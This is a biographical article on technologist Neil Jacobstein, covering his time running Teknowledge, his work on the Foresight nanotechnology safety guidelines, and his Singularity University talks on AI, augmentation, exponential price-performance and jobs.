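# Neil Jacobstein on the Future of AI and Nanotechnology

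## His career in artificial intelligence and nanotechnology

Neil Jacobstein is a technology executive and lecturer who has worked in both artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology. He headed Teknowledge, one of the first companies set up to sell AI, and has chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing since 1992. He was also president and later AI chair of Singularity University, a teaching organisation in California. He is known mainly for his talks on what AI can do for people and businesses. He is optimistic about both fields and has also pressed for safety research and built-in controls.

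Jacobstein trained in environmental fields, not in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology. He took a bachelor's degree in environmental sciences at the University of Wisconsin and a master's in human ecology at the University of Texas, and Stanford mediaX's *Neil Jacobstein* (2014) also lists four years of environmental research at the Center for the Biology of Natural Systems. He came to computing through Xerox PARC, the Palo Alto laboratory whose researchers built much of what became the modern personal computer. He was a graduate research intern there in the Learning Research Group of Alan Kay, a computer scientist who wanted the computer to be a medium for thinking and learning, and he also consulted for PARC's Software Concepts Group. His biographies give no years for either job.

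### Teknowledge and the business of expert systems

Teknowledge opened in Palo Alto in 1981 to sell expert systems, which were then the most promising kind of AI. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist. *Knowledge Engineering Services* (1981), an early Teknowledge brochure, explained the method to managers unfamiliar with it. A "knowledge engineer" writes down what the specialist knows as IF-THEN rules. For example, a rule for computer repair might be "IF the disk does not spin and the power supply is sound, THEN suspect the motor." The full set of rules is called the knowledge base. Separate software takes the facts of a case, finds the rules whose IF parts are true, and draws their THEN parts as conclusions, which may satisfy the IF parts of other rules.

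That second piece of software does not depend on the subject, so a company can sell it without rules, as a "shell" for customers to fill. Teknowledge based its shells on EMYCIN, which was developed from MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics. It also sold training, from a one-day seminar to a 48-week course, and built custom systems. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), a recorded meeting of expert-system pioneers, Denny Brown, who joined Teknowledge in January 1982, recalled that the custom work came to earn the most. He put revenue in the mid-1980s at roughly $25 million a year. The company went public in 1986.

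In the 1981 brochure, Teknowledge had expected "an explosion" in the availability of expert systems over the coming decade. But Tech Monitor, a trade news outlet, later reported that the company found demand for expert-system software growing more slowly than it had hoped, and expected a yearly loss of about $2.9 million on sales of about $20.5 million. Teknowledge then lost $6.7 million on sales of $3.8 million in a single quarter, after which, Tech Monitor reported, it cut 60 of its 200 employees and closed its direct sales operation. In 1989, before the decade was over, it lost its independence in a merger with American Cimflex, a Pittsburgh maker of robotic systems, whose shareholders took 58% of the combined company.

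Jacobstein spent the following years selling AI to customers who had lived through this disappointment, and the pioneers at the museum's meeting disagreed about its cause. Brown blamed cost, because each custom system took a great deal of skilled labour and had to work with the customer's existing software, and only some of them paid off. Douglas Lenat, one of the founders, said that a knowledge base gets harder to keep consistent as it grows, so each new rule takes longer to add than the last. Every system also lacked the millions of everyday facts that any person brings to a job. Peter Friedland, another founder, thought that success had hurt the vendors too, because customers that came to depend on an expert system preferred to build the next one in-house. Lenat also said that the founders had been "over-optimistic" and had trained people who went on to build poor systems, which put companies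 off the whole technology.

It is unclear when Jacobstein joined Teknowledge. The 1981 brochure does not list him among the technical staff, and the earliest firm date comes from a letter in which Cimflex Teknowledge (1994) told him about stock options its board had granted to executives in November 1993. Brown said that Jacobstein and Frederick Hayes-Roth, a speech-recognition researcher from the original staff, ran Teknowledge after it separated from the merged company in about 1992 or 1993, but Brown had left in 1987 and knew about this period only from reading. Under the two men, most of the firm's income came from research contracts with DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It also made software for banks.

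Jacobstein, by then president and chief executive, bet on the bank product, TekPortal, which gathers a customer's accounts at different institutions into one view. Teknowledge's *Form 8-K* (2003), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives revenue of $11.1 million for 2002, down from $17.3 million the year before, and a loss of $2.8 million. Government work made up 74% of revenue and had shrunk far less than commercial sales. Jacobstein concluded that Teknowledge could survive on government research alone if it had to, but he still saw "major upside potential" in finance and kept investing in it. He called the company "well-positioned to improve its financial performance in 2003".

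Jacobstein's forecast held only briefly, if at all. Teknowledge's revenue was $2.2 million in the last quarter of 2002, the bad quarter he had been explaining. In the first quarter of 2005 it was $1.6 million, according to the company's *Form 10-QSB* (2006), and on 22 August 2005 Teknowledge sold TekPortal to Intuit for $7 million and used the money to pay off most of its debts. By the first quarter of 2006 revenue was down to $608,000, and management warned of possible bankruptcy. The missed forecast is poor evidence of how Jacobstein reasons about technology, because a chief executive's remarks in an earnings release are written to reassure shareholders.

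The same filing describes what the company's engineers were trying to build. They had a prototype spreadsheet that could reason about concepts and plans as well as numbers, and "software wrappers", which enclose a program, monitor it and block harmful instructions, even from a previously unknown virus. Management also complained that computers mostly carry out commands, when they could act as "interactive colleagues or associates" with some model of the user and the task. That is close to what Jacobstein would later call augmentation, the use of AI to extend what people can do rather than replace them.

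None of this saved Teknowledge. By September 2007, its cash had fallen to $92,314, against liabilities of $2.7 million (*Form 10-QSB*, 2008). Most of the liabilities were a reserve for possible corrections to what the company had charged the government. Management had hoped for patent settlements, but in *Teknowledge Corp. v. Cellco Partnership*, a federal suit against Verizon Wireless, Illston (2009) found every asserted claim of the company's '175 patent invalid. The number matches that of a patent on retrieving changed files automatically that Jacobstein coinvented. Brown dated the bankruptcy to December 2013, and the SEC revoked the company's registration in August 2015. Jacobstein had moved on to other work by then, though his biographies do not give the date he left.

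### The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing

In 1992, Jacobstein began a second career alongside his first when he became chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. This nonprofit research group studies whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible in the long run, what it might be used for, and which safeguards designers could build into it.

Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed building of objects by placing molecules exactly where a design calls for them. It is much more ambitious than the nanotechnology already in sunscreens and coatings, where manufacturers make very small particles in bulk without controlling where each molecule goes. A proposed molecular device called an assembler would place the molecules. Some designs have the assembler also build copies of itself, and most of the safety worries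 about the field come from those designs, because a machine that copies itself could in principle multiply out of control. No such machine existed when Jacobstein became chair, so the institute was working on the feasibility and safety of a hypothetical technology.

The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Jacobstein held office, is easily confused with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that the engineer K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. The two institutes worked closely together. Jacobstein's biographies say he briefed and advised Foresight, but none calls him its president. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Neil Jacobstein, B.S. (Summa cum Laude), M.S*, a profile from about 2007, names him as a coauthor of the Foresight Guidelines, voluntary safety rules for the field. He also briefed the White House science office, and in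 2005 he spoke at a National Academy of Sciences workshop on whether molecular manufacturing could work.

### The applications conference of 2005

In the same year he chaired the seventeenth conference on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI). AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held it in Pittsburgh in July 2005 alongside its national research conference. Biographies usually say that Jacobstein chaired the meeting, but *AAAI-05 Technical Program Schedule*, which one of the speakers posted beforehand (Massa, 2005), lists him and Bruce Porter of the University of Texas at Austin as program cochairs and shows them both announcing the awards for deployed applications.

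The main papers at IAAI were case studies of systems already in use in an organisation, whereas a paper at an ordinary AI conference can succeed by showing that a new technique beats an old one on a standard problem. Jacobstein and Porter wrote in their preface to the proceedings, AAAI (2005), that each case study included measurements of the benefit that AI had brought. The systems that year performed tasks such as scheduling work, underwriting insurance claims and determining the structure of proteins. A separate track covered emerging applications, where the engineering was promising but had not yet produced benefits. Applications could use any technique from hand-written rules to genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection.

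Jacobstein gave an invited talk at the 2006 IAAI conference called "Electrifying Knowledge Work: 362 Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence 1989–2006", an average of about twenty applications a year since the series began. He continued to review papers for IAAI for years afterwards. This focus on applications continues in his later talks, where he tends to argue for AI by pointing to systems in use and the value they produce.

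It is a good test for answering people who think AI has produced only promises, as many did in 2005. It is an incomplete guide to AI in general, because a programme of deployed successes leaves out the projects that failed and so can't show how likely the next company is to succeed. Teknowledge's customers had faced that uncertainty. Jacobstein knew it too; his company sold TekPortal less than six weeks after the Pittsburgh meeting closed.

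### Stanford and Singularity University

Jacobstein then moved toward teaching, spending 2006–2007 as a fellow in Stanford University's Digital Vision Program, where he ran a workshop called Robust Futures. AAAI still listed him under Teknowledge on its 2007 conference committee. From 2007 to 2022 he was a Distinguished Visiting Scholar at Media X, a Stanford programme that connects companies with the university's research on people and technology. His subject there was augmented decision systems, software that helps people make decisions. He also spoke during this period at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

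He reached his largest audience through Singularity University, where he was a founding faculty member. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPrize competitions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started it in 2008, and it set up at the NASA Research Park in Mountain View. Despite its name, it grants no degrees. It runs courses and conferences, largely for executives and entrepreneurs, on what it calls exponential technologies, meaning those whose performance for a given price keeps doubling at a steady interval. A technology that doubles every two years is 32 times better after ten years and about a thousand times better after twenty. These gains depend on the interval staying steady, which no law of nature guarantees. INKtalks' *Neil Jacobstein* reports that the university's mission includes the "responsible development" of these technologies to meet humanity's "grand challenges".

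The institution's name comes from the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer predict what follows. Most accounts of it involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. By contrast, the systems Jacobstein sold in the 1990s and early 2000s, before he joined the institution, each did one narrow job.

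Jacobstein was president of Singularity University from October 2010 to October 2011. He then directed its executive teaching and co-chaired its AI and robotics track, and by 2019 Stanford's biography listed him as the track's sole chair. He was leading the track when he gave most of the talks and interviews for which he is known, and when he took part in a 2015 workshop in Puerto Rico on the risks of AI. Singularity University published SingularityHub, the news site that covered many of those talks, so much of the reporting on Jacobstein comes from his employer.

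Outside the university, he joined the founding editorial board of *Science Robotics* in 2016 and served for six years on a US National Academies committee on earth and life sciences. The most recent biography, which the Aspen Institute published in or after 2022, lists the presidency and the AI chair as past posts. It says he is on Singularity University's AI and robotics faculty and still chairs the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.

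## Safety rules for nanotechnology, 1999 to 2006

Jacobstein's work on safety rules began at a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The Foresight Institute sponsored it with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which he chaired. Foresight lists twelve participants, including Jacobstein; Foresight's two founders, Drexler and Peterson; Ralph Merkle, who designed molecular machinery; and Glenn Reynolds, who taught law. The other seven were Philippe Van Nedervelde, Pat Parker, Ed Niehaus, Mark Miller, Tanya Jones, Greg Burch and James Bennett.

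The people who drafted the first version of the Foresight Guidelines hoped that the organisations funding nanotechnology research would adopt it. Most of them wanted the technology built. In *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, Khushf (2004) described Foresight and its allies as people who celebrated molecular manufacturing and tried to show that engineers could develop it responsibly. Jacobstein led two further discussions of the draft in 1999, and Merkle attached it to his testimony to Congress that June.

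### The Engelbart talk

Jacobstein presented the draft at Stanford in January 2000, at a colloquium for Doug Engelbart, a computing pioneer who wanted computers to help groups solve hard problems. The date comes from the Foresight Institute's history of the Guidelines.

Jacobstein began *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing* with the benefits, telling the audience that builders would one day turn carbon from the air into a diamond-like material with 50 times the tensile strength of titanium alloys, at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram. He said a computer the size of a sugar cube would have the power of a billion Pentium processors, doctors would repair damaged cells, and factories would emit nothing. Launch vehicles would have about a fiftieth of the structural mass, at under a dollar a pound, which together would cut the cost of reaching low orbit more than a thousandfold. He credited the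 launch estimate to a 1977 study, but that was nine years before Drexler's first book on the subject, so the study can hardly have priced rockets built this way.

Jacobstein expected the low prices to come from assemblers that copy themselves, the same ability that lay behind most of the safety worries.

Jacobstein quoted Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought that molecular manufacturing could upset the balance of power more than nuclear weapons had. He also warned about ecosystems. Living things have evolved together for billions of years, in ways that biologists only partly understand, and people had already released thousands of synthetic compounds into ecosystems, often with damaging results. Engineers tend to go directly from a problem to its solution, disturbing many loops of cause and effect. People call some of the results "side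 effects" because they are secondary to the designer's purpose, but Jacobstein said that they are "just effects in the system". He wanted designers to look for these effects before building anything, though he conceded that the interactions were still poorly understood.

### How the safeguards would work

A machine that copied itself once an hour, and whose copies did the same, would have more than 16 million descendants after a day. The growth would stop only when the machines ran out of something they needed or received a command to stop. Most of the safeguards Jacobstein listed would cause one of these two things to happen.

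- **An artificial fuel.** The device runs only on a substance that does not exist in nature. If it escapes, it starves, and so does every copy it has made.
- **A sealed laboratory.** Researchers run hazardous experiments behind a physical barrier, which still holds if the device itself has a design fault.
- **A default off state.** The device works only while something keeps it switched on, as a car accelerates only while the driver presses the pedal. A fault or a lost connection therefore stops it.
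- **A broadcast signal.** The device needs a transmission from outside in order to copy itself. When the operators turn off the transmitter, all the copies stop multiplying at once.
- **Control paths through the whole device.** Each part depends on signals that pass through the others, so a piece that breaks off can't carry on working alone.

The first public version of the Guidelines added termination dates and a defence against evolution. One copying error in a replicator's unencrypted blueprint produces a slightly different machine, which may still work and may even spread faster. To prevent this, a replicator would store its blueprint in encrypted form, so that a single error would scramble the whole blueprint on decoding and the faulty copy could build nothing.

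These measures are meant to prevent accidents, and they depend on builders choosing to include them, which someone making a weapon would not do. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) judged that built-in protections would probably prevent accidents but would only hinder abuse, which he considered the real problem.

### The recombinant DNA precedent

Jacobstein wanted researchers to regulate themselves early because he expected governments to act late and out of fear. His model was the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued for recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genes from different organisms. He said they worked so well that the NIH later relaxed them, once researchers had gained experience and found the rules too cautious.

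The transcript of his talk dates this episode to 1971, which is too early. The transcript is unedited, so the error may not be Jacobstein's, and the Guidelines published that June give roughly the right date. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) dates the papers that opened up the technique to 1972. According to Reynolds, scientists discussed the risks at a first Asilomar conference in 1973, called for a moratorium on the most worrying experiments in 1974, and met there again in 1975 to work out detailed rules, which the NIH turned into official guidelines in July 1976.

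The biologists used special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could survive only inside them, which is the same idea as an assembler that needs an artificial fuel. But the precedent is weaker evidence than Jacobstein made it out to be. Lewis, who was sympathetic to molecular manufacturing, found no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar, and concluded that the scientists who had seen no significant risk were correct. The episode therefore shows that researchers will follow rules they have written themselves, but not that such rules would contain a dangerous replicator, because the organisms turned out not to be dangerous.

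The biologists also had a reason to agree quickly. The moratorium had halted experiments they wanted to run, and the new rules let them start again. Lewis pointed out that no work in molecular nanotechnology was waiting for guidelines.

The analogy works fairly well for companies. The NIH rules covered only research that the NIH funded, but many private firms submitted their work for review anyway, and Reynolds notes that standard licensing agreements came to require it. To create similar pressure, the drafters at Monterey proposed insurance discounts for firms that complied and wanted to limit access to advanced technology to those willing to regulate themselves. This works as long as the compliant firms have something the others need.

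The rules are much harder to apply to governments. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and a large plant that inspectors can find, whereas Reynolds observed that nanotechnologists worked with computers and with microscopes that some laboratories built themselves. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later draft of the rules, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that states had violated the treaty against biological weapons "on a massive scale" from the start, and he used this as an argument against relying on bans. It is at least as strong an argument against relying on voluntary rules, because a hostile state can openly refuse them.

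### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000, while the Monterey group was still debating whether the draft was ready to publish, Wired printed "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon until the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him in 1999 that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

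Joy feared what nanotechnologists call "gray goo", a mass of replicators that would outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere. He thought a laboratory accident could start it, and that destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. He found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive. After a career of trying to make software reliable, he believed engineers overestimate their ability to design things that work as intended. He proposed giving up research on the most dangerous technologies, which he called relinquishment.

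In an interview excerpted by the Foresight Institute, Merkle replied that a ban that is 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignore it. The Guidelines repeat the figure. Ray Kurzweil, who later cofounded Singularity University, also rejected relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he thought the technology inevitable and favoured ethical guidelines and oversight. Reynolds added the practical objections that a narrow ban would leave most of the research that leads to an assembler legal, while a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology.

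Merkle's argument works against a ban that only responsible developers would obey. But the 0.01% would ignore the Guidelines too, so voluntary rules are no better at stopping them. Unlike a ban, the Guidelines let responsible developers keep working, so they may have defences ready when someone else attacks. The disagreement with Joy is then about whether defence can keep up with attack. Joy thought it could not, and neither Merkle's reply nor the first Guidelines gave much reason to think otherwise.

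Joy contributed to the rules as a guest at a workshop that Jacobstein led in May 2000, where Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Jacobstein worked the feedback into version 3.7, which Foresight published on 14 June as the first public version. In the announcement, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Jacobstein called it a case of technologists "exercising social responsibility long in advance". Jim Von Ehr, the head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wanted funding agencies to require a pledge to follow the rules. Two of Zyvex's senior scientists had helped prepare them.

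### Doubts about feasibility

Many scientists thought the discussion premature because they did not believe anyone could build an assembler. Khushf reports that many regarded Drexler's version of molecular manufacturing as science fiction. The best-known critic, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said that Drexler ignored the constraints of chemistry and lived "in a pretend world where atoms go where you want".

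At a Foresight conference in 2001, Jacobstein gave a talk titled *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*. In the abstract, he asked whether the Guidelines were justified in treating self-replicating assemblers as theoretically feasible, and how strong the proposed safeguards were. He did not answer these questions there, but he had given much of his case at Stanford the year before. He said then that the debate had moved on from whether the technology was possible to how and when it would come. He argued that control of matter at the molecular level plainly exists, since plants build wood from carbon dioxide and a fertilised egg becomes a baby. He also showed slides of laboratory work, including carbon structures from Smalley's own group and an IBM experiment in which a fine probe broke up a cluster of molecules and rearranged them into a ring.

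The biological examples don't fully support his case, because they show only that molecular machines are possible in cells, using materials that cells can handle. Drexler proposed machines that would build diamond-like solids by placing molecules mechanically, and Smalley objected to that step. Jacobstein did at least treat the dispute as open. His 2004 version of the Guidelines recommends that researchers address controversies over feasibility quickly and in public.

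### The later versions and Rothblatt's critique

In the 2000 version, the drafters assumed that molecular manufacturing would probably involve self-replicating machines and tried to make them safe. By 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued that manufacturers would not need such machines. Small machine tools, fixed in place like robots on an assembly line, could make parts, and larger tools could join the parts into finished products. A machine taken out of such a factory would be inert. Jacobstein accepted this, and version 4.0, which the Foresight Institute published that year, includes a rule against using self-replicating machines for manufacturing.

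He also rewrote the rules as three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users scored their own compliance with each item from 0 to 5, a method Jacobstein borrowed from industrial quality-control programmes. The scorecards made the rules more concrete, but nobody checked the scores. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and the founder of a biotechnology company, objected in a July 2005 lecture that users had no guidance on what to do with their scores.

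Rothblatt mainly criticised the guidelines' emphasis on replication. The drafters considered self-replicating machines unnecessary and unlikely, she said, but nearly half of the guidelines dealt with them. She also objected to an outright ban because replicators working in the open might help after a disaster. She proposed an international organisation, created by treaty, with the exclusive right to produce them. Kurzweil agreed that the world would eventually need replicators for defence, because defences that could not replicate would not reach every outbreak in time.

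Jacobstein had comments from Rothblatt, Joy, Kurzweil and others when he wrote version 5 later that year. In April 2006 he drafted version 6. Christine Peterson's release note, *Foresight nanotech R&D guidelines new version released*, presents the draft's new and reworded rules as a response to recent critiques. The note does not name Rothblatt, but the draft moves partway towards her position. It keeps the rule against autonomous replicators, which carry everything they need to copy themselves, but accepts that replicators under outside control might be useful in medicine and environmental monitoring, and that society might need them as an "immune system" against attack. Jacobstein admitted that such a system could be turned against what it protected, as in autoimmune disease. He did not take up the idea of a treaty monopoly.

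Jacobstein was also more open about the limits of design in the 2006 draft. He recommended several layers of independent controls on any replicator, an approach he later applied to AI, but wrote that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most of them. He therefore wanted monitoring and government regulation alongside voluntary rules, though he still believed that professional norms prevented unsafe practice at least as well as law did. The drafters had originally hoped for formal adoption, but he acknowledged that open talk of long-term risks and regulation "made acceptance difficult".

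In 2009, Lewis thought that even the revised Guidelines paid too much attention to runaway replicators. He wrote that Drexler's circle had recognised by 1988 that such an accident was a distraction, and the harder problems were surveillance, jobs and who would own the machines.

### The forecast for 2010 to 2020

Jacobstein had told the Stanford audience that nanotechnology researchers, if polled informally, would usually say around fifteen years, "sometime in the 2010 to 2020 timeframe". He said that the date depended on research funding and on how fast the technology evolved, but that "it will happen".

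Molecular manufacturing did not arrive within the decade. In 2025 and 2026 no factory used it, and no general-purpose assembler existed. Research had advanced on designed proteins and on DNA that folds itself into chosen shapes, which Lewis counted as steps towards the goal. But those molecules largely assemble themselves, and Jacobstein had promised a machine that would put them in place.

The people he polled were working on the technology and had reason to expect it soon. He supported their answer by citing the rapid progress of computer hardware, which is a different problem. A more cautious estimate was available from his own side in Foresight's June 2000 announcement, which quoted him and said full development was "still decades away". Lewis used the same words nine years later. Joy's estimate of twenty years was also wrong, so optimists were not the only ones who made this mistake.

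A lack of funding may explain some of the delay. Khushf wrote in 2004 that Drexler was still trying to get molecular manufacturing into the US government's nanotechnology programme, and that only one company, Zyvex, had the stated goal of building assemblers. Jacobstein had become more careful by 2006, when he wrote that productive molecular systems might take "over a decade to develop and mature".

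Nobody has been able to test the rules for replicators, because no one has built an assembler. Only the parts of the Guidelines on nanoparticles, which Jacobstein expanded in 2004 and 2006, applied to existing products. They called for faster toxicology studies and for protecting workers from inhaling the particles.

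## His optimism about AI and his worry about jobs

In September 2007, Jacobstein took his case for practical AI to the Singularity Summit, where the audience expected much more from the technology. The summit was held on 8–9 September at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Its organiser, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was a nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe. The institute's press release, which Christine Peterson posted in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and the wildcard of advanced software* (2007), described Jacobstein as a "prominent AI expert and CEO of Teknowledge", a company that was almost out of money by then.

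In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for Reason magazine, Bailey (2007) wrote that about 600 people came. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, told them that human-like AI would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years". Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, called his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity". Neither had happened by then. According to *העתיד קרוב לליבי* (2007), a Hebrew blog post that lists the recordings, Jacobstein gave a talk called "Innovative Applications of Early Stage AI" and then joined a panel with Goertzel and the forecaster Paul Saffo. Bailey did not mention Jacobstein, so the talk's title is the best evidence of what he said. It closely matches the talk on 362 deployed applications that he had given at the IAAI conference the year before.

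He is not on the speaker lists for the later Singularity Summits, which ended in 2012. Many of his later talks were at other "summits", which Singularity University ran.

### What he saw driving AI

Jacobstein made the broadest version of his case at one of these events, a finance conference in 2014. 33rd Square's *Neil Jacobstein On the AI Landscape* (2014) quotes him as saying that AI is "more than just a lever, it's a fulcrum", because it increases the leverage of all the other exponential technologies. Nanotechnology is a good example. Peterson had pointed out before the 2007 Summit that experiments with real molecules are slow and expensive, and that software able to model them would speed up the field.

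He also imagined an artificial neocortex, a machine version of the brain's outer layer. The human neocortex is about the size of a large dinner napkin, but he suggested that engineers could build one as large as a room, Manhattan or the planet to interpret data from billions of sensors. AI companies now fill enormous buildings with chips, so he was right about the scale, but they train neural networks on huge amounts of data rather than copying the neocortex. He reportedly told the same audience that most key applications of the previous fifteen years had combined machine learning, hand-built knowledge and designs inspired by biology. Machine learning took over most of the field in the following decade, and hand-built knowledge, which Teknowledge had sold, became much less important.

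In 2017 he told a manufacturing conference in Boston that AI had seven drivers: capital, algorithms, hardware, data, talent, applications and responsibility (33rd Square, *Neil Jacobstein on the Latest in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The first six help to explain why AI was improving, while the seventh is something he wanted from the people who build and use it. His hardware example was the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip Google had designed for neural networks. He had described the flow of capital at an earlier Boston event, apparently in 2016. Venture investors put more than $3 billion into AI from 2011 to 2015, and over 100 AI companies merged or were bought (CRN, *Artificial Intelligence Explodes At Investment, Enterprise Levels*).

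The drivers hold up better than some of the companies he cited. He praised General Electric's "new software fabric" for factory floors and IBM's move to bring Watson, which had won a quiz show, into manufacturing. General Electric's industrial software sales fell far short of its plans, IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022, and neither company led the later advances in AI.

CRN also paraphrases him as saying that AI went from science fiction to the factory floor in half a decade. That is hard to reconcile with his own study of more than 360 applications, which went back to 1989. He told the 2017 audience he had learned from the study that "it's not just better, faster, cheaper, it's different", meaning that AI had let organisations do things they never knew they could do. This is a bigger claim than that AI saves time or money, and harder to check, because a company can measure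 how much faster it schedules its staff but has no earlier figure for a task that nobody used to do.

### People working with machines

Jacobstein said in 2017 that there was "an emerging symbiosis between human intelligence and machine intelligence" behind the scenes at most AI start-ups and research labs. He had discussed augmentation with High (2016) in *Artificial Intelligence Chair At Singularity University On How AI Will Augment Human*. In 2018 he gave the keynote speech at a reception for business leaders in Munich. Egon Zehnder's *Adapting to Exponential Futures* (2018), an interview linked to that speech, is subtitled "Striking a Technology-Human Balance".

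The usual argument for augmentation is that people and machines have different weaknesses, so a team of both should do better than either alone. Jacobstein's examples don't show this very well. One was Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, which he reportedly presented as the future of research, with people and computers working together. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em in January 2017 without a human partner. Its researchers had designed the algorithms before the match, but the program worked out its strategy from the rules of the game.

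Another of his examples was CogSketch, from Ken Forbus and Andrew Lovett at Northwestern University. It matched human performance on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which the taker picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. Psychologists value the test because people who do well on it tend to be good at abstract reasoning in general. But that link comes from testing people, and a program could solve the patterns but do little else. Forbus claimed only that most machine vision research stopped at labelling what is in a scene, and that CogSketch was a step towards reasoning about it.

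Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) later tested the general claim in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the machine at the task and to hurt when the machine was better, presumably because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions, which is discouraging for the "augmented decision systems" that Jacobstein studied at Stanford. Most combinations still beat the person working unaided, so AI did augment people in that weaker sense. But an employer who could use the machine alone would also want to know whether adding a person improves the results.

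Jacobstein saw at least part of this problem. He told SingularityHub in 2015 that people would eventually have to "co-evolve" their thinking with machines "or be eclipsed". On this view, augmentation works only as long as people keep improving alongside the machines. They can learn to use better tools, but the brain changes far more slowly than Jacobstein expected computers to change.

### Doubling every 18 to 24 months

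Jacobstein put a figure on that speed in *The Future of Work*, a 2015 essay for Pacific Standard magazine. He wrote that exponential technologies, including nanotechnology, robotics, synthetic biology and AI, double their price performance every 18 to 24 months. In about 2002, while still running Teknowledge, he had already offered to discuss "doubling times for knowledge and computer hardware" in a seminar, according to its abstract, the University of Otago's *The AI Industry*.

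Price performance is the amount of performance that a dollar buys. If it doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain in ten years, while doubling every 18 months gives about a 100-fold gain. After twenty years the gains are about 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold, so a six-month error in the doubling time changes the forecast by a factor of about ten.

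Jacobstein's figure was too cautious for AI, at least recently. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a language model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The claim is much weaker for the rest of his list. Robots need motors and gears, which do not get cheaper nearly as fast as chips, and molecular manufacturing had no product whose price anyone could track.

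Even where the figure is right, it does not measure usefulness. A hundredfold gain means a customer can buy the same computation for 1% of the old price, or a hundred times as much for the same money. Whether that helps depends on what was holding the customer back. Teknowledge's customers were short of skilled people to write and maintain rules, and a faster computer would not have done that work. Neural networks, by contrast, became practical largely because computation became cheap enough, decades after researchers had understood the basic method. Because usefulness can lag behind price performance for years and then jump, a smooth price-performance curve is a poor guide to when a particular job will change.

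Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, raised a related objection at the 2007 Summit. According to Bailey, he said that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year over the past century, and that neither economic growth nor life expectancy showed any sign of accelerating. At that rate the economy grows about 17% in a decade, while Jacobstein's technologies would improve at least 32-fold. Ray Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that economic statistics miss how much better products have become. A new iMac in 2007 cost about half as much as an Apple II had in 1977 and could do vastly more.

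Kurzweil's reply is a good answer to the question of whether life has improved. It helps Jacobstein less, because he went on to argue that the new wealth could support people who lose their jobs. Governments tax income and sales, and they can't collect revenue from a computer being better than it used to be.

### What jobs are for

Despite his optimism about AI, Jacobstein complained in the 2015 essay that some AI researchers "underplay the very real risk" that machines would take over white-collar work faster than the economy created jobs for people. He expected new businesses to create many jobs, but thought that losses could outpace gains "at least in the short term". In the longer term, AI might do many of the new jobs better and more cheaply too.

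He also saw that augmentation could reduce the demand for labour. People who present it as the safe alternative to automation tend to overlook this. If AI lets one accountant do the work of five, a firm needs fewer accountants unless its customers want five times as much accounting. Lower prices sometimes increase demand that much, but they may not.

Jacobstein thought that people discussing unemployment fail to distinguish three things that a job provides: money, an incentive to contribute, and self-esteem and community. Separating them allows a different remedy for each. A basic income could replace the money. For self-esteem and community, he wanted society to place more value on raising children, caring for old people, repairing cities and looking after the environment, and to pay for this out of the new wealth. He said only that society could build in incentives to contribute and that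 this would take time.

He expected resistance to a basic income. Taxes are unpopular and companies move their headquarters offshore, so the gains "may not be easily shared" through the existing tax system. People with jobs object to handouts for the lazy, but he answered that laziness has nothing to do with unemployment caused by technology. Some rich people worry that payments rob the poor of their self-esteem, and he replied that feeding unemployed people's children probably comes first. These are good answers to the moral objections, but he had no answer to the tax problem. He told SingularityHub that year that policy rarely comes "before a trainwreck".

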